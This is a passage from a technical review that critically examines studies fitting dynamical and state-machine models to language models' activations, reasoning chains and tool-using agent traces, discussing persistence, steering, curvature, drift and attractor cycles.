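| Llama-8B | 4.60 → 4.65 | 0.70 → 0.82 | 0.48 → 0.60 |
| Qwen-1.5B | 2.60 → 5.30 | 0.78 → 0.79 | 0.39 → 0.61 |
| Qwen-14B | 3.00 → 5.80 | 0.78 → 0.77 | 0.43 → 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5-32B and QwQ-32B | 5.25 → 5.59 | 0.74 → 0.79 | 0.55 → 0.60 |

Transition structure sharpened in every pair, but persistence fell slightly for the Qwen-14B pair, despite the paper's title. Persistence also fell in a Llama model that the researchers trained on reasoning themselves and measured during training.

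The increase in transition structure adds little information beyond the other two columns. If staying in the same regime is the only transition more likely than chance, transition structure equals persistence minus 1/K, where K is the number of regimes. With the effective number of regimes as K, this formula reproduces all eight values in the last column to within 0.02. For Qwen-14B, it gives 0.78 − 1/3.0 = 0.45 before training and 0.77 − 1/5.8 = 0.60 after, so that increase comes almost entirely from the larger number of regimes.

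The averages come from the models' last layers, although the researchers say elsewhere that last layers mostly reflect the next word and should be avoided. Averages that include middle layers show the same pattern.

### Persistence depends on the number of regimes

In some of the control experiments, which fixed the number of regimes at five for every model, the reasoning-tuned version was more persistent in all 12 combinations of three model pairs and four benchmarks. One of these controls used only arithmetic problems that both versions of a model had solved, so a difference in accuracy could not explain the result. For Qwen-14B, persistence rose from 0.71 to 0.90, and the average regime lengthened from 2.86 to 8.65 sentences.

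A theorem in the same paper suggests a reason to be cautious about the Qwen-14B result obtained with a fixed number of regimes. If a regime has a 90% chance of continuing at each step, a fitted model could split it into two identical copies and choose between them at random each time. The model's predictions would be the same, but each copy would have only a 45% chance of continuing. Persistence is therefore not identifiable when the model has more regimes than the data require. The base versions of Qwen-1.5B and Qwen-14B had only about three effective regimes when BIC chose the number, so a limit of five may have split their regimes and made them appear less persistent.

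BIC may also be biased, because it allows more regimes when there is more data, and models trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning tend to write longer solutions. Comparing base and tuned solutions cut to the same number of sentences would avoid this.

### What shuffling the sentences rules out

Harrasse and colleagues also shuffled the sentences within each solution and refitted the switching model. For the reasoning version of Qwen-14B on arithmetic, shuffling shortened the average regime from 7.98 sentences to 3.04. The switching model's R² for predicting the next state was 0.061 higher than a single linear rule's in the original order, but 0.349 lower after shuffling. The same reversal occurred for every other language model in this test.

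The control shows that the order of the sentences matters, so the fitted regimes are more than clusters of similar vectors. It does not show that the activations switch between regimes, because shuffling would also damage the fit if they drifted steadily from the start of a solution to its end. Surrogate data with the same gradual drift but no switching would provide a harder test.

The unshuffled results also complicate the claim that reasoning training creates richer regimes. On the two benchmarks for which the paper lists gains, switching improved R² by 0.035 to 0.116 over a single linear rule, and the improvement was larger for the base model than for its reasoning version in all six comparisons. The fitted rules also predicted the reasoning versions less accurately overall. In another set of tests, R² was 0.24 to 0.48 for reasoning versions and 0.45 to 0.65 for base models.

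The CEBRA encoder places neighbouring sentences close together, which could itself create persistence. As another control, the researchers retrained it with random pairs of non-neighbouring sentences from the same solution. The reasoning versions still had higher persistence and transition structure in all 12 settings, so the encoder's grouping of neighbours is not the source of the difference.

Some evidence also suggests that the regimes correspond to recognisable kinds of text. A separate language model labelled each sentence by its role, such as setting up the problem or checking a result. In the reasoning version of Qwen-1.5B, one regime contained 78% of the sentences about managing uncertainty and 68% of those about self-checking. The match would be modest if that regime contained 60% of all sentences, and stronger if it contained a smaller share.

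### Interventions on the fit and on the network

In their state-swap test, Harrasse and colleagues randomly reassigned the fitted rules, so that the rule for one regime predicted the steps of another. Predictions became much worse, especially in later layers. This shows that the rules differ from one another and that each suits particular steps. The researchers describe the test as a causal intervention, but it intervened only on the fitted rules, not on the language model.

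The four numbers from the logistic map show why this is weak evidence about the network. One fitted regime added 0.2 and the other left the value unchanged. Swapping them makes every one-step forecast wrong by 0.2, even though the system has only one rule and never switches.

The transplant experiment did change a network's activations. The researchers fitted a switching model to a reasoning version and used it to steer the base model as it wrote. Every 20 tokens, they took these steps:

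1. Compress the base model's current activation vector with the reasoning version's encoder.
2. Find the nearest regime and look up its most likely successor.
3. Calculate how the predicted next state would change if that successor were more likely.
4. Translate the change back into an activation vector and add a small push in that direction.

They tested this on problems that the base model had failed in all eight attempts. With steering, Qwen-1.5B solved 60% of the arithmetic problems at least once in eight attempts, and Llama-8B solved 46%. On the other benchmarks, the figures were 22% to 33%.

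The comparison figure is zero only because of how the problems were selected. A model with a 10% chance of solving a problem on each attempt will fail eight times in a row 43% of the time. In eight further attempts without steering, it has a 57% chance of solving the problem at least once. The experiment therefore needs new attempts by the unsteered model, which the paper does not report. The experiment also lacks a control that pushes the activations equally hard in a random direction, which could show whether the fitted dynamics matter or any disturbance helps.

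Even with these controls, success would not clearly show that the reasoning version's transitions had been transferred. The most likely next regime is usually the current one, so the procedure would mostly push the base model to stay in it. The researchers also fitted the transitions with one step per sentence but applied them every 20 tokens.

### Pruning unpromising attempts

A more practical test used the regimes to choose among attempts at a problem. The researchers first gave each regime a value based on how often solutions that passed through it were correct. Their method, PrefixGuard, starts four solutions, stops each at a quarter of its token budget, and keeps the one with the best score. The score penalises time in regimes associated with failure, and also includes the likelihood of the transitions and a measure of quality from the encoder. PrefixGuard then finishes the solution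 it kept, generates some new attempts, and chooses a final answer by a fixed formula.

PrefixGuard beat self-consistency, the standard method of taking the most common answer from several attempts, in 11 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark. The average gain was 4.5 percentage points. It scored 2.1 points lower than self-consistency with Qwen-14B on general knowledge. Eleven gains out of twelve would be unlikely if the method made no difference, but several individual gains were smaller than the variation between runs. The largest gain, 12.5 points, came from a setting in which self-consistency's score had a standard deviation of 21.7 points.

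The result suggests that activations early in a solution carry information about whether it will succeed. It does not show how much the dynamics contribute, because the score has several components. A simple probe trained on the same early vectors to predict correctness would be a good control. If the probe selected solutions equally well, the regimes and transitions would not be needed for this purpose.

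### Linear maps across layers and tokens

In *Decoding Transformer Dynamics via Koopman Subspaces*, Kayal and Dashti (2026) treated layers as time steps and found that copying the current layer's activations is a very strong baseline for predicting the next layer's. They applied dynamic mode decomposition to seven Qwen and Llama models reading exam questions on 57 subjects. For each subject, they fitted one linear map meant to turn the activations at any layer into those at the next.

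In Qwen2.5-3B, the map's predictions were off by about 18% of the length of the true vector on average. The map failed completely at the first layer, did fairly well at the last, and explained about 99% of the variance at the layers in between. The researchers also tested copying on five subjects, where the error was 0.190 for the map and 0.245 for copying. Their formula for explained variance, 1 − error², would give about 0.96 for the map and 0.94 for copying. The map is better, but most of its high score comes from each layer adding only a small change to the residual stream.

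Kayal and Dashti also used each map's strongest modes as a fingerprint of the subject. For 72% of subjects, the most similar fingerprint belonged to a subject in the same broad category, against 24% by chance. They acknowledge that they did not compare the fingerprints with a static summary, such as each subject's average activation vector. The fingerprints might therefore reflect where the activations are rather than how they change.

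Joshi, Mukherjee and Utyuzhnikov (2026), in *DMDINTEL*, use the token clock, but follow a model as it reads a text rather than as it writes one. They fitted a linear rule to the activations of models trained to classify short texts, such as product reviews. They then ranked the words by how strongly each changed the activations along the five leading modes. These rankings matched a reference list of important words better than rankings from several established methods, including PCA.

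Joshi and colleagues use dynamic mode decomposition to rank words, and it can rank them well without correctly describing how the activations change. Because the texts are only 15 to 100 tokens long, even a close linear fit would be weak evidence that the description is correct. The reference list of important words is also the output of another language model, GPT-4.1, but they checked samples of it against human rankings and found moderate to good agreement.

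### Chaos in chains of thought

Jaca and colleagues mainly used the token clock to test whether small differences between two chains of thought grow exponentially, as they do in a chaotic system. They made tiny changes to the vectors that represent the prompt of a small reasoning model, with 1.5 billion parameters, and let it write. The model always chose the most likely token, so random sampling could not make the chains diverge.

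In about 90% of cases, the two versions wrote the same words at first. The distance between their activations stayed small and sometimes even shrank. Eventually the slightly different activations led to a different token, and the two versions quickly diverged. An exponential curve generally fitted this pattern poorly, so the researchers also counted how many tokens the model wrote before the first differing token.

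They interpret the results, along with similarities to the Lorenz system in how the paths revisit earlier states, as signs of chaos. A simpler explanation for the jumps is that choosing a token involves a threshold. If two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny change can reverse their order, and the model then continues from different text. This makes the output sensitive to small changes without the steady exponential growth of small differences that defines chaos in smooth systems.

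Because of the jumps, a compact state may omit a tiny difference that later determines which word the model writes. Including the tokens the model has written as inputs to the fitted rule avoids much of this problem.

In a separate analysis on the layer clock, a small disturbance grew over the first few layers, levelled off, and shrank in the last layers. That result does not hold on the token clock, where the paths separated.

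### Reasoning without words

Some experimental models reason by feeding an activation vector back in as the next input instead of choosing a token, which removes the threshold that Jaca and colleagues observed. *Interpreting Latent CoT Reasoning as Dynamical Systems* (Duraipandian, Boyane and colleagues, 2026) studied two methods of training such models, CODI and COCONUT, in GPT-2-small. It treated each of these latent steps as one time step, and each of 8,792 arithmetic problems gave a path of only six steps.

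They describe CODI as a stable attractor and COCONUT as an unstable, expanding system. The labels depend largely on the ratio between successive step sizes:

λ(t) = log( ‖z(t+1) − z(t)‖ / ‖z(t) − z(t−1)‖ )

A positive λ means the steps are getting longer. Duraipandian and colleagues use step growth as a substitute for sensitivity to disturbances, but the two can differ. For example, if a rule adds 1 to the state at the first step, 2 at the second and 3 at the third, λ is positive because the steps keep growing, but two copies that start a small distance apart stay exactly that far apart. Shrinking steps are also weak evidence of an attractor, especially over a path of six states.

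The researchers also disturbed the inputs directly, which is a better test of stability. The disturbances had a larger effect in COCONUT relative to the size of the vectors. The researchers attribute this to COCONUT's smaller vectors, which would make the same absolute change look larger. Running the models for many more steps from disturbed starting points would show whether the paths converge.

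Nearly all the responses in these studies came from models working alone on a short, well-defined problem. Harrasse and colleagues limit their conclusions to mathematical, symbolic and multi-step reasoning that a model writes out. They do not claim that the same structure applies to tool use, long-horizon planning or agents.

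## Internal activations across the turns of an agent's episode

No published study appears to have fitted an explicit equation or a switching model to a language model's activations over whole tool-using episodes. Kayal and Dashti used layers as time steps, while Carson and Reisizadeh used the sentences of a single response, as did *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States*. Researchers who record activations at every turn have instead measured the shape of the path between turns, or compared it with a prediction based on the agent's behaviour.

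### An equation for drift in the output

The closest thing to a fitted equation across turns describes a model's output instead of its activations. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, asked whether models move further and further from their instructions in long conversations. At each turn they calculated D, the KL divergence between the tested model's next-token probabilities and those of a reference model, GPT-4.1. (KL divergence is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they come to differ.) In one task, the model had to rewrite a passage for eight turns under fixed rules while the user pushed for a looser style. The researchers fitted

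D(t+1) − D(t) = a + bD(t) + noise

If b is negative, D tends to fall when it is above −a/b and rise when it is below. Every fitted b was negative, so Dongre and colleagues concluded that drift settles at a stable level.

A negative b is weak evidence of this, because noise alone would produce one. Suppose D's value at each turn is an independent draw around a fixed mean. A high value will usually come before a lower one, because most values are lower. The regression then gives b = −1 and an R² of 0.5. When GPT-4.1 and Llama-3.1-70B got no reminders of the rules, their fits gave b = −0.96 and −1.05, both with an R² of 0.49. These fits are therefore no evidence that a force gradually pulls D back, though D may well stay within limits.

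The fit for Llama-3.1-8B with reminders gave b = −2.44. Under the fitted rule, each deviation from the resting level is 1 + b times the last, so deviations would change sign and grow by 44% at every turn, making the resting level unstable. An eight-turn conversation has only seven transitions, so the estimates of b are probably imprecise.

### The curvature and spread of a path

Liang and colleagues directly measured the activations of Qwen3-14B, Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-8B on four tasks. Two come from τ-Bench, a benchmark in which an agent helps a simulated customer with a flight booking (Airline) or a shop order (Retail), using tools that read and change a database. In the other two, Math and Code, a simulated user reveals the problem one piece at a time.

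With one activation vector h(t) per turn, the step between turns is v(t) = h(t) − h(t−1). The first measure, temporal curvature, is the cosine of the angle between two successive steps:

κ(t) = v(t)·v(t−1) / (‖v(t)‖ ‖v(t−1)‖)

A value of 1 means the path continued in the same direction, 0 means it turned at a right angle, and −1 means it went straight back. The second measure, the variance slope, is the slope of a straight line fitted to the variance of all the vectors up to each turn. It is positive if the vectors spread out as the episode continues.

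Failed episodes had lower average curvature than successful ones in all six combinations of task and model. The gap was 0.148 for Code, 0.088 for Airline with Qwen3-32B, and between 0.03 and 0.05 for the other four. Failed episodes also had lower variance slope in all six, but the difference was not significant in the two Airline settings (p = 0.30 and 0.057). Liang and colleagues interpret these results to mean that failing agents reverse direction and converge too early.

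### How much curvature noise produces

Curvature has the same problem as b in Dongre and colleagues' equation. Successive steps share the vector h(t−1), which ends one step and starts the next. If noise pushes that vector away from the mean, the first step moves away from the mean and the second moves back toward it.

Suppose the vectors fluctuate around a fixed mean with total variance σ². Let a be the correlation between one turn and the next, and a² the correlation between turns two apart. The expected squared length of a step is then 2σ²(1 − a), and the expected product of two successive steps is −σ²(1 − a)². If the fluctuations spread over many dimensions, the cosine will be close to the ratio of these two numbers:

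κ ≈ −(1 − a)/2

For pure noise, with a = 0, curvature is −0.5. It rises towards 0 as a approaches 1 and the path becomes a random walk, so negative curvature can arise without any reasoning. A change of 0.1 in a shifts the curvature by 0.05, so differences in a of 0.06 to 0.30 would account for all six gaps. The successful Code episodes are an exception, with an average curvature of +0.096. A positive average requires steps that tend to point the same way, which could happen if the activations drift steadily as the user adds requirements.

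The correlation a also affects the variance slope. If a is 0, the expected variance is the same after five turns as after twenty, so the slope is zero. In a random walk, the variance grows each turn by a sixth of the squared length of a typical step. For steps of a given size, increasing a makes the curvature less negative and the slope higher, which matches the pattern in the successful episodes. The two measures may therefore reflect a single difference between successful and failed episodes.

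Episode length also affects the slope. Liang and colleagues found that failed episodes were systematically longer because of retries and stalls. When activations fluctuate around a mean, their variance levels off with time, so a longer episode has a lower slope even if nothing else differs. With a = 0.5, the slope over 20 turns is half the slope over 10.

Liang and colleagues argue that recording one vector per turn removes the effect of episode length, but it does so only when episodes are compared at the same turn, as in their turn-by-turn plot for Math. Their main comparison averages curvature over all of an episode's turns, so longer episodes would score lower if later turns involve more reversals. Later turns can differ from earlier ones. *Do Agents Think Deeper?* (2026) found that, during a coding episode, many more of a Qwen model's layers strongly influenced other layers at turn four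 than at turn one.

### What the latest input explains

Alternating inputs, such as messages from a customer and results from a database, could also make the path go back and forth.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents*, measured this effect in ordinary tool-using episodes. They analyzed 167 changes in activations from one input to the next. Along the direction in which these changes varied most, whether the input came from a tool or a user explained 51% of the variation in Qwen3-8B and 72% in Qwen3-32B. Along the average direction of change, position in the episode explained 57% and 65% of the variation, respectively. A researcher can therefore predict much of the movement along these directions from only the input's source and its position in the episode.

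*The Assistant Axis* (2026) found a similar dependence on input in conversations without tools. The researchers identified a direction in activation space that separates a model's usual assistant character from the other characters it can play. They then tracked three models' positions along this direction for up to 15 turns, with another language model playing the user. The models stayed near the assistant end when discussing code, but drifted away from it in conversations that resembled therapy or were about the nature of AI.

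This drift may reflect the user's messages rather than internal dynamics. A numerical summary of the latest message predicted a model's position with an R² of 0.53 to 0.77, but predicted the change in position since the previous response with an R² of only 0.10. We would expect both results if the position depends on the message and users tend to stay on one subject. For instance, if the message fully determined the position, and successive positions had a correlation of 0.8, the latest message would explain (1 − 0.8)/2, or 10%, of the variance in the change. Regressing the position on both the latest message and the previous position would show how much it still depends on the previous position after accounting for the message.

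In Liang and colleagues' Airline episodes, the mix of actions, and so of inputs, differed between successes and failures. Three consecutive replies to the customer made up 23.6% of the three-turn sequences in failed episodes and 9.1% in successful ones. Long runs of one kind of input should reduce reversals, so this difference would narrow the observed gap. Other differences could widen it. For example, 39% of sequences in failed episodes included a change to the database, compared with 15% in successful ones.

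Liang and colleagues partly addressed this by comparing successes and failures within each type of three-turn sequence. The measures still distinguished successes from failures in several types, especially three replies in a row, but hardly at all in sequences made up mostly of database lookups. However, 20 types of sequence, two measures and two domains allow 80 comparisons, of which about four would reach the 5% level by chance.

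A better control would pair successful and failed attempts at the same task, cut them to the same number of turns, and match the order of customer messages and tool results. The researcher would then replay both transcripts through an unrelated model. If that model's activations showed the same gap in curvature, the gap would come from the text and would not be specific evidence about the acting agent's internal state. A gap that appeared only in the acting agent would be much better evidence that the agent processed the task differently in the two attempts.

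### Using the measures to trigger more reasoning

A measure could be a useful warning sign even if its cause is mundane. Liang and colleagues tested this on τ-Bench with the two Qwen models, which can act with or without first writing out a long chain of reasoning. One trigger turned reasoning on when curvature fell below a threshold, and another did so when the variance slope rose above a threshold. The success rate rose from 24.1% without reasoning to 39.6%, and average token use fell by 11.2%.

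Most of this gain did not come from the measures. Curvature needs three vectors, so the triggers cannot work before the third turn, and Liang and colleagues had the model reason on the first two turns under every policy except "never". Averaging their results over the two domains and two models gives the following:

| When the model reasons | Average success |
|---|---|
| Never | 24.1% |
| First two turns only | 34.9% |
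| Always | 35.3% |
| First two turns, then when the variance slope is high | 38.1% |
| First two turns, then when curvature is low | 39.4% |
| First two turns, then when a trained classifier expects failure | 39.7% |

Reasoning on the first two turns accounts for 10.7 of the 15.5 points. The 39.6% figure also uses the better of the two triggers in each setting, and the curvature threshold behind the reported result ranges from −0.10 to −0.20 across settings. A threshold chosen for doing best on a set of tasks will usually do somewhat worse on new ones.

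The variance trigger fires when the slope is high, but failed episodes have low slopes, so it tends to call for reasoning in episodes that look successful. It still did nearly as well as the curvature trigger, which raises a further doubt. This may be because some extra reasoning after the second turn helps more or less whenever it comes. Timing does seem to matter somewhat, because on Retail with Qwen3-14B, reasoning before predicted replies to the customer gave 29.0%, while reasoning before predicted database lookups gave 39.3%. There is no comparison with a trigger that fires equally often but at random turns.

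### Replaying another agent's transcript

*REVEAL* describes an experiment close to the replay control, although its main purpose was to improve weaker agents. A strong model, GPT-5.6-sol, made four attempts at each task. Three open models then processed the transcripts as though they had written them, and the researchers recorded their activations. For each cycle of feedback and response, they calculated four quantities:

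- U, the size of the change from the end of the last response to the end of the new input.
- C, how much of that change remains at the start and at the end of the new response.
- V, how highly the activations just before the response rank the words that it will contain.
- S, the cosine between the change in one cycle and the change in the next.

S resembles Liang and colleagues' curvature, but the two changes it compares share no vector, so it has no built-in bias towards negative values. It is probably biased towards positive values, because every change runs from the last word of a response to the marker that opens the next one, and so includes whatever usually separates those two positions.

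A similar caution applies to C. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks, C was lower at the end of a response than at the start in 147 of the 148 layers tested. This could mean that the effect of feedback fades as a model responds, or that the activations at the end of one response resemble those at the end of the previous one, whatever the feedback was.

The most informative result for interpreting curvature is that S correlated strongly across the three models. When they replayed the same Terminal-Bench transcripts, the correlations were 0.68 to 0.95, even with differences between tasks removed. The difference in S between successful and failed attempts at a task also correlated across models, at 0.73 to 0.98. None of these models had written the text, so much of what S measures must be available from the text. Whether successful or failed attempts had the higher S varied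 from task to task.

### Steering with the replayed transcripts

The researchers then used the measures to build a steering direction for each open model. They took successful and failed attempts at the same task and matched cycles with similar U and V. They kept the half of the pairs that differed most in C and S. For each pair, they compared how the open model's activations changed from the end of the input to the response, and averaged the differences into one vector. During new attempts, they added this vector to the model's activations once before each response.

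The table shows how many of the 89 tasks each model completed. The middle column is for a direction built from successful and failed attempts without using the four measures.

| Model | No steering | Steering without the measures | Steering with the measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 30 (33.7%) | 32 (36.0%) | 35 (39.3%) |
| Gemma-4-31B | 18 (20.2%) | 22 (24.7%) | 23 (25.8%) |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3 (3.4%) | 6 (6.7%) | 9 (10.1%) |

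Steering helped all three models. It also helped on 500 expert-level questions, where Qwen3.6-27B went from 18% to 22%. But Qwen's gain on Terminal-Bench was only five tasks, or 5.6 percentage points. If the steered and unsteered runs were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 7 points, which is larger than the gain. The measures account for only three, one and three additional tasks, so there is little evidence that turn-to-turn dynamics improved the steering.

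The researchers also built the direction from tasks they used to score it, drawing on 124 attempts at 33 tasks from the test collection. They acknowledge that they held out no tasks and did not test transfer to new ones. The vector could encourage habits that happen to suit those 33 tasks, though it could hardly store their solutions. Scoring the other 56 tasks separately would be a simple first check. A completely new set of tasks would be better, because the researchers also chose the layer and steering strength empirically. Testing a random vector of the same size would show whether the direction matters.

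### Predicting activations from behaviour

In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) first fitted equations to an agent's choices, then checked whether its activations moved as the equations predicted. This avoids a common weakness of path measures, because the prediction does not depend on the activations.

In their game, an agent has four buttons, A to D. One shows red 90% of the time and the others 50%. The agent presses one button per round for 2 to 15 rounds, sees the colour each time, and finally has to name the biased button. The fitted model has a memory m with one number per button, and each new result adds evidence e(t), the change in the log-probability that each button is the biased one. When β is zero or positive, the memory follows

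m(t) = e^(−β) m(t−1) + e(t)

(In e^(−β), e is the mathematical constant, not the evidence.) The agent keeps all the evidence when β = 0 and gradually forgets it when β is positive. A negative β requires a different rule, in which each new result counts for less than the one before. Other parameters determine how closely the agent's choices follow its memory. The equation is a small state-space model with known inputs, and its eigenvalue, e^(−β), is estimated from behaviour alone.

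Guiomar and colleagues fitted the model to gpt-oss-20b at two levels of reasoning effort. β was close to zero with high effort and negative with low effort, and the low-effort agent's choices depended only weakly on the memory. In one 15-round game, the evidence favoured button C until about round 11 and then button A. The equations therefore predict that the high-effort agent's state will move from C to A, while the low-effort agent's state will stay near C.

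For each round, the researchers averaged the activations of the last five tokens of reasoning and compared the result with the average for each choice. With high effort, the activations moved away from the C average at round 12, were briefly closest to the B average, and stayed near the A average from round 14. With low effort, they stayed near the C average for the whole game.

However, the researchers show this path for only one example game, and they describe the result as correlational. The choice of tokens also makes the prediction easier to satisfy. By the last five tokens of its reasoning, the model has usually chosen a button and may have just written its letter. The activations come from an early layer, where the identity of recent words should still be prominent. The path may therefore follow the button the model is about to press, and the equations were already fitted to those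 presses.

Guiomar and colleagues ran a control on the readout. They trained probes to predict the choice from activations across 50 games at each effort level. The probes reached an R² above 0.8, but scored near zero when trained at one level and tested at the other. This suggests that the model encodes choices differently at the two levels, but R² also falls sharply if all the activations shift by a constant amount between levels, even if the encoding is the same.

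A stricter test would use the activations from when the colour appears, before the model has written any reasoning about it. The equations predict specific values for the agent's memory at that moment, including how strongly it still favours its second choice. Across many games, a probe could test whether the activations contain those values after controlling for the latest colour and the last button. Researchers could then change the activations along the probe's direction and see whether later choices shift by the amount the fitted β predicts.

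## Models fitted to an agent's actions and messages

Guiomar and colleagues estimated their agent's memory from its button presses alone. This kind of outside fitting is often the only option, because companies rarely give customers access to a model's activations, but anyone who runs an agent can log what it does. Most logs are messier than those from a game with four buttons, so researchers usually reduce each message to a label and fit a finite-state machine with the labels as its symbols. Allchin used the same kind of automaton for tasks.

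### From a log to a machine

Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automata from Agent Traces*, build such a machine as follows:

1. Give each message an activity label, such as "search" or "edit", based on the tool that the agent called or on who sent the message. An episode becomes a sequence of labels, called a trace.
2. Arrange the traces in a prefix tree, which has a separate node for every distinct beginning of a trace.
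3. Merge all nodes that have the same last activity.
4. Drop any transition that occurs only once in the whole collection, unless it is the only way out of its state.

Their example is the trace user, search, edit, search, execute. Its prefix tree is a line of six nodes, including the start. Two of the nodes end in a search, one straight after the user's message and one after the edit. Merging them leaves five states and turns part of the line into a loop:

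start → user → search

search → edit → search

search → execute

The machine now accepts traces that nobody recorded, such as one in which the agent executes right after the first search or one in which it goes around the loop ten times. Suppose the collection holds 50 copies of the original trace and one trace in which the agent executes right after an edit. Step 4 drops the transition from "edit" to "execute" because it occurs once and "edit" has another continuation.

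Merging lets the machine follow new episodes but also discards memory. In the checkout example, the machine could not distinguish the agent's first look at the tax function from a second look after a failed fix.

### Twelve datasets and four language models

Cho and colleagues built state machines with 7 to 43 states for twelve public datasets of coding, customer service, web and desktop agents, with 184 to 8,337 traces each. Replay fitness, the share of activities in a held-out trace that the machine could follow, averaged at least 99.7% in every dataset. The machines also rejected at least 99.9% of shuffled traces, but this test is easy because a single pair of activities in an unfamiliar order is enough for rejection. When the researchers deleted one activity from a telecom customer service trace, the machine still accepted the trace 39% of the time.

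Step 3 always creates one state per label, plus the start, so the small number of states reflects the choice of labels and is not a finding about agents. The same airline customer service data gave 6 states with 5 coarse labels and 18 states with 17 finer ones. A hidden Markov model with the same number of states fitted some of the data equally well, which the researchers call independent confirmation, but they had set its number of states to match.

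Because the state is just the last activity, the machine predicts the next activity no better than a table of which activity tends to follow which. Across five datasets, using the last activity still reduced the average uncertainty about the next one to 0.93 bits, from 2.44 bits when predicting only from how common each activity was. (One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss.) Some of this regularity comes from the harness, which returns a result after each tool call regardless of the model.

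However, the last activity is not a complete state. In 2,000 traces from the coding agent SWE-agent, the uncertainty about the next activity was 1.06 bits given the last activity and 0.80 bits given the last two. One likely reason is that half of all visits are to a single state for text sent to the agent, and that state doesn't record which command produced the text.

The customer service datasets contain traces from four language models: GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. For each type of task, Cho and colleagues built one machine from all four models' traces, and it replayed them all perfectly. This suggests that the machine describes the tools and tasks more than the model, though the perfect replay is less surprising given that the machine was built from the same traces. When they built a machine from one model's traces and tested it on another's, average fitness was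 0.962 for airline tasks, 0.972 for retail and 0.990 for telecom, so the models differ a little in which steps they take. The models can also differ in ways that fitness doesn't measure, since an agent that searches once and an agent that searches fifty times can both score 1. Fitness also can't distinguish successes from failures, so the researchers predict failure from other features, such as how often an agent visits each state.

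### What recorded traces leave open

Cho and colleagues acknowledge that their machine records which activities followed which, and does not identify the process that generated them. A theorem that E. Mark Gold published in 1967 explains why a better algorithm could not simply fix this. Traces are positive examples, which show what an agent did but never what it could not do. Gold proved that no method can identify every finite-state language from positive examples alone, even with an endless supply of them. (A language here is the set of all sequences that a machine can produce.)

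Suppose an agent edits and tests until the tests pass, and the longest trace so far has five rounds. The agent might be able to continue indefinitely, or the harness might stop it after five. If the limit is five, a learner who assumes there is no limit will never discover the mistake, because every future trace will fit. If there is no limit, a learner who always takes the longest trace so far as the limit will never reach the right answer. No compromise between these strategies works either, because a learner who can settle on "no limit" must do so after some finite number of traces, and a harness whose limit equals the longest of those traces could have produced them all.

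Negative examples would help. *Learning Correct Behavior from Examples* (2026) contrasts passive learning from traces with active methods, which query the system during learning. An active method might need thousands of queries, which is impractical for an agent that operates a live website. Frequencies in the traces can also serve as indirect negative evidence. If many traces have five rounds and none of several thousand has six, there is probably a limit of five. This inference is valid only if the traces are random samples from a process that doesn't change.

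### Merging states by what happens next

*ATLAS* (Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues, 2026) uses frequencies in this way to model an agent that tries to gain administrator rights on deliberately vulnerable Linux machines. The researchers recorded 20 runs of up to 20 turns on each of 12 machines. A language model sorted the commands and their results into categories, giving each turn a pair of labels. The researchers then used the Alergia algorithm on the labelled runs to learn a Markov chain, a state machine with a probability for each transition.

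Alergia also starts from a prefix tree, but it merges two nodes only if they have the same label and similar probabilities for what comes next. In Cho and colleagues' example, the two searches would stay separate if the agent nearly always edited after the first and executed after the second. The states can therefore carry some information about earlier steps, and the number of states depends partly on the data.

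This requires many traces. For nodes with n₁ and n₂ visits, Alergia treats two frequencies as different only if the gap between them exceeds

√(½ ln(2/ε)) × (1/√n₁ + 1/√n₂)

where ε sets how strict the test is. Cho and colleagues used ε = 0.005 when they ran Alergia for comparison. At that setting, two nodes with 1,000 visits each stay separate if their frequencies differ by 11 percentage points, but two nodes with 20 visits each need a difference of 77 points. One of the ATLAS chains has 57 states from at most 400 turns, or about seven visits per state. With seven visits to each node, no difference is large enough. Most of the states in that chain probably come from the labels, as they do in Cho and colleagues' machines.

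The chains are easy to read. In one scenario, after the agent discovered it could run any command as administrator, it used this ability immediately only 30% of the time. But each label pair combines a command with its result, so the chain describes the agent and the Linux machine together. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues do not report how well the chains predict new runs.

They did test whether the chains could guide weaker models. Their most successful method tracked a model's position in the chain and suggested one action at a time. With this help, a 14-billion-parameter model succeeded in 23 of 60 attempts instead of 1, and an 8-billion-parameter model in 17 instead of 3. The attempts used the same Linux machines that the chains came from, and the method also discouraged repetition and detected dead ends. The chains contain a useful strategy, but it can help another model even if the chains'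 states match nothing inside the original agent.

### Loops in text

Other researchers ask where a process ends up if it runs for a long time. In the simplest case, a model repeatedly transforms its own output. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, had eight models paraphrase 1,000 English sentences 15 times in succession. They found that each version T(i) tended to resemble the one two rounds earlier, and measured this with

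τ = 1 − average of d(T(i), T(i−2))

where d is the edit distance between two versions, scaled to run from 0 to 1. GPT-4o-mini, for example, scored 0.83. A text that stopped changing would also score highly, so the better evidence for a cycle is that the even-numbered versions resembled one another, as did the odd-numbered ones.

A paraphrase has to differ from its input, and a model can meet this requirement by returning to the version before the input. If this explains the two-step cycle, a model that must avoid its last two versions should produce a longer cycle. When Wang and colleagues supplied the previous version along with the current one, the cycle lengthened to three steps. The two-step cycle persisted when they alternated among four models or chose randomly among four prompts. Replacing 5% of the text with synonyms after each round lowered τ only from 0.77 to 0.73, while swapping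 words lowered it to 0.62.

In the basic version of this loop, the model starts each round with a fresh context and receives only the latest text, whereas an agent's context accumulates. Apart from random sampling, the latest text is the loop's complete state. The cycle therefore cannot depend on activations that last from one round to the next, so different models can take turns in it.

In *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models*, Tacheny (2025) tracked similar loops with text embeddings, vectors that a separate model computes to represent a text's meaning. A model with 8 billion parameters rewrote one sentence about music 50 times. When it was instructed to make the wording slightly more fluent and keep the meaning, successive versions had similarities of 0.82 to 0.95, where 1 means identical. When it was instructed to summarize and then negate the text, the similarities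 mostly ranged from 0.2 to 0.6 and the text never settled.

Tacheny describes the fluent rewriting as convergence to an attractor, but a model that follows an instruction to preserve meaning will produce similar embeddings whether or not one exists. Convergence from several different starting sentences, or a return after a disturbance, would be better evidence. The number of clusters was also five, two or one, depending on the allowed cluster width.

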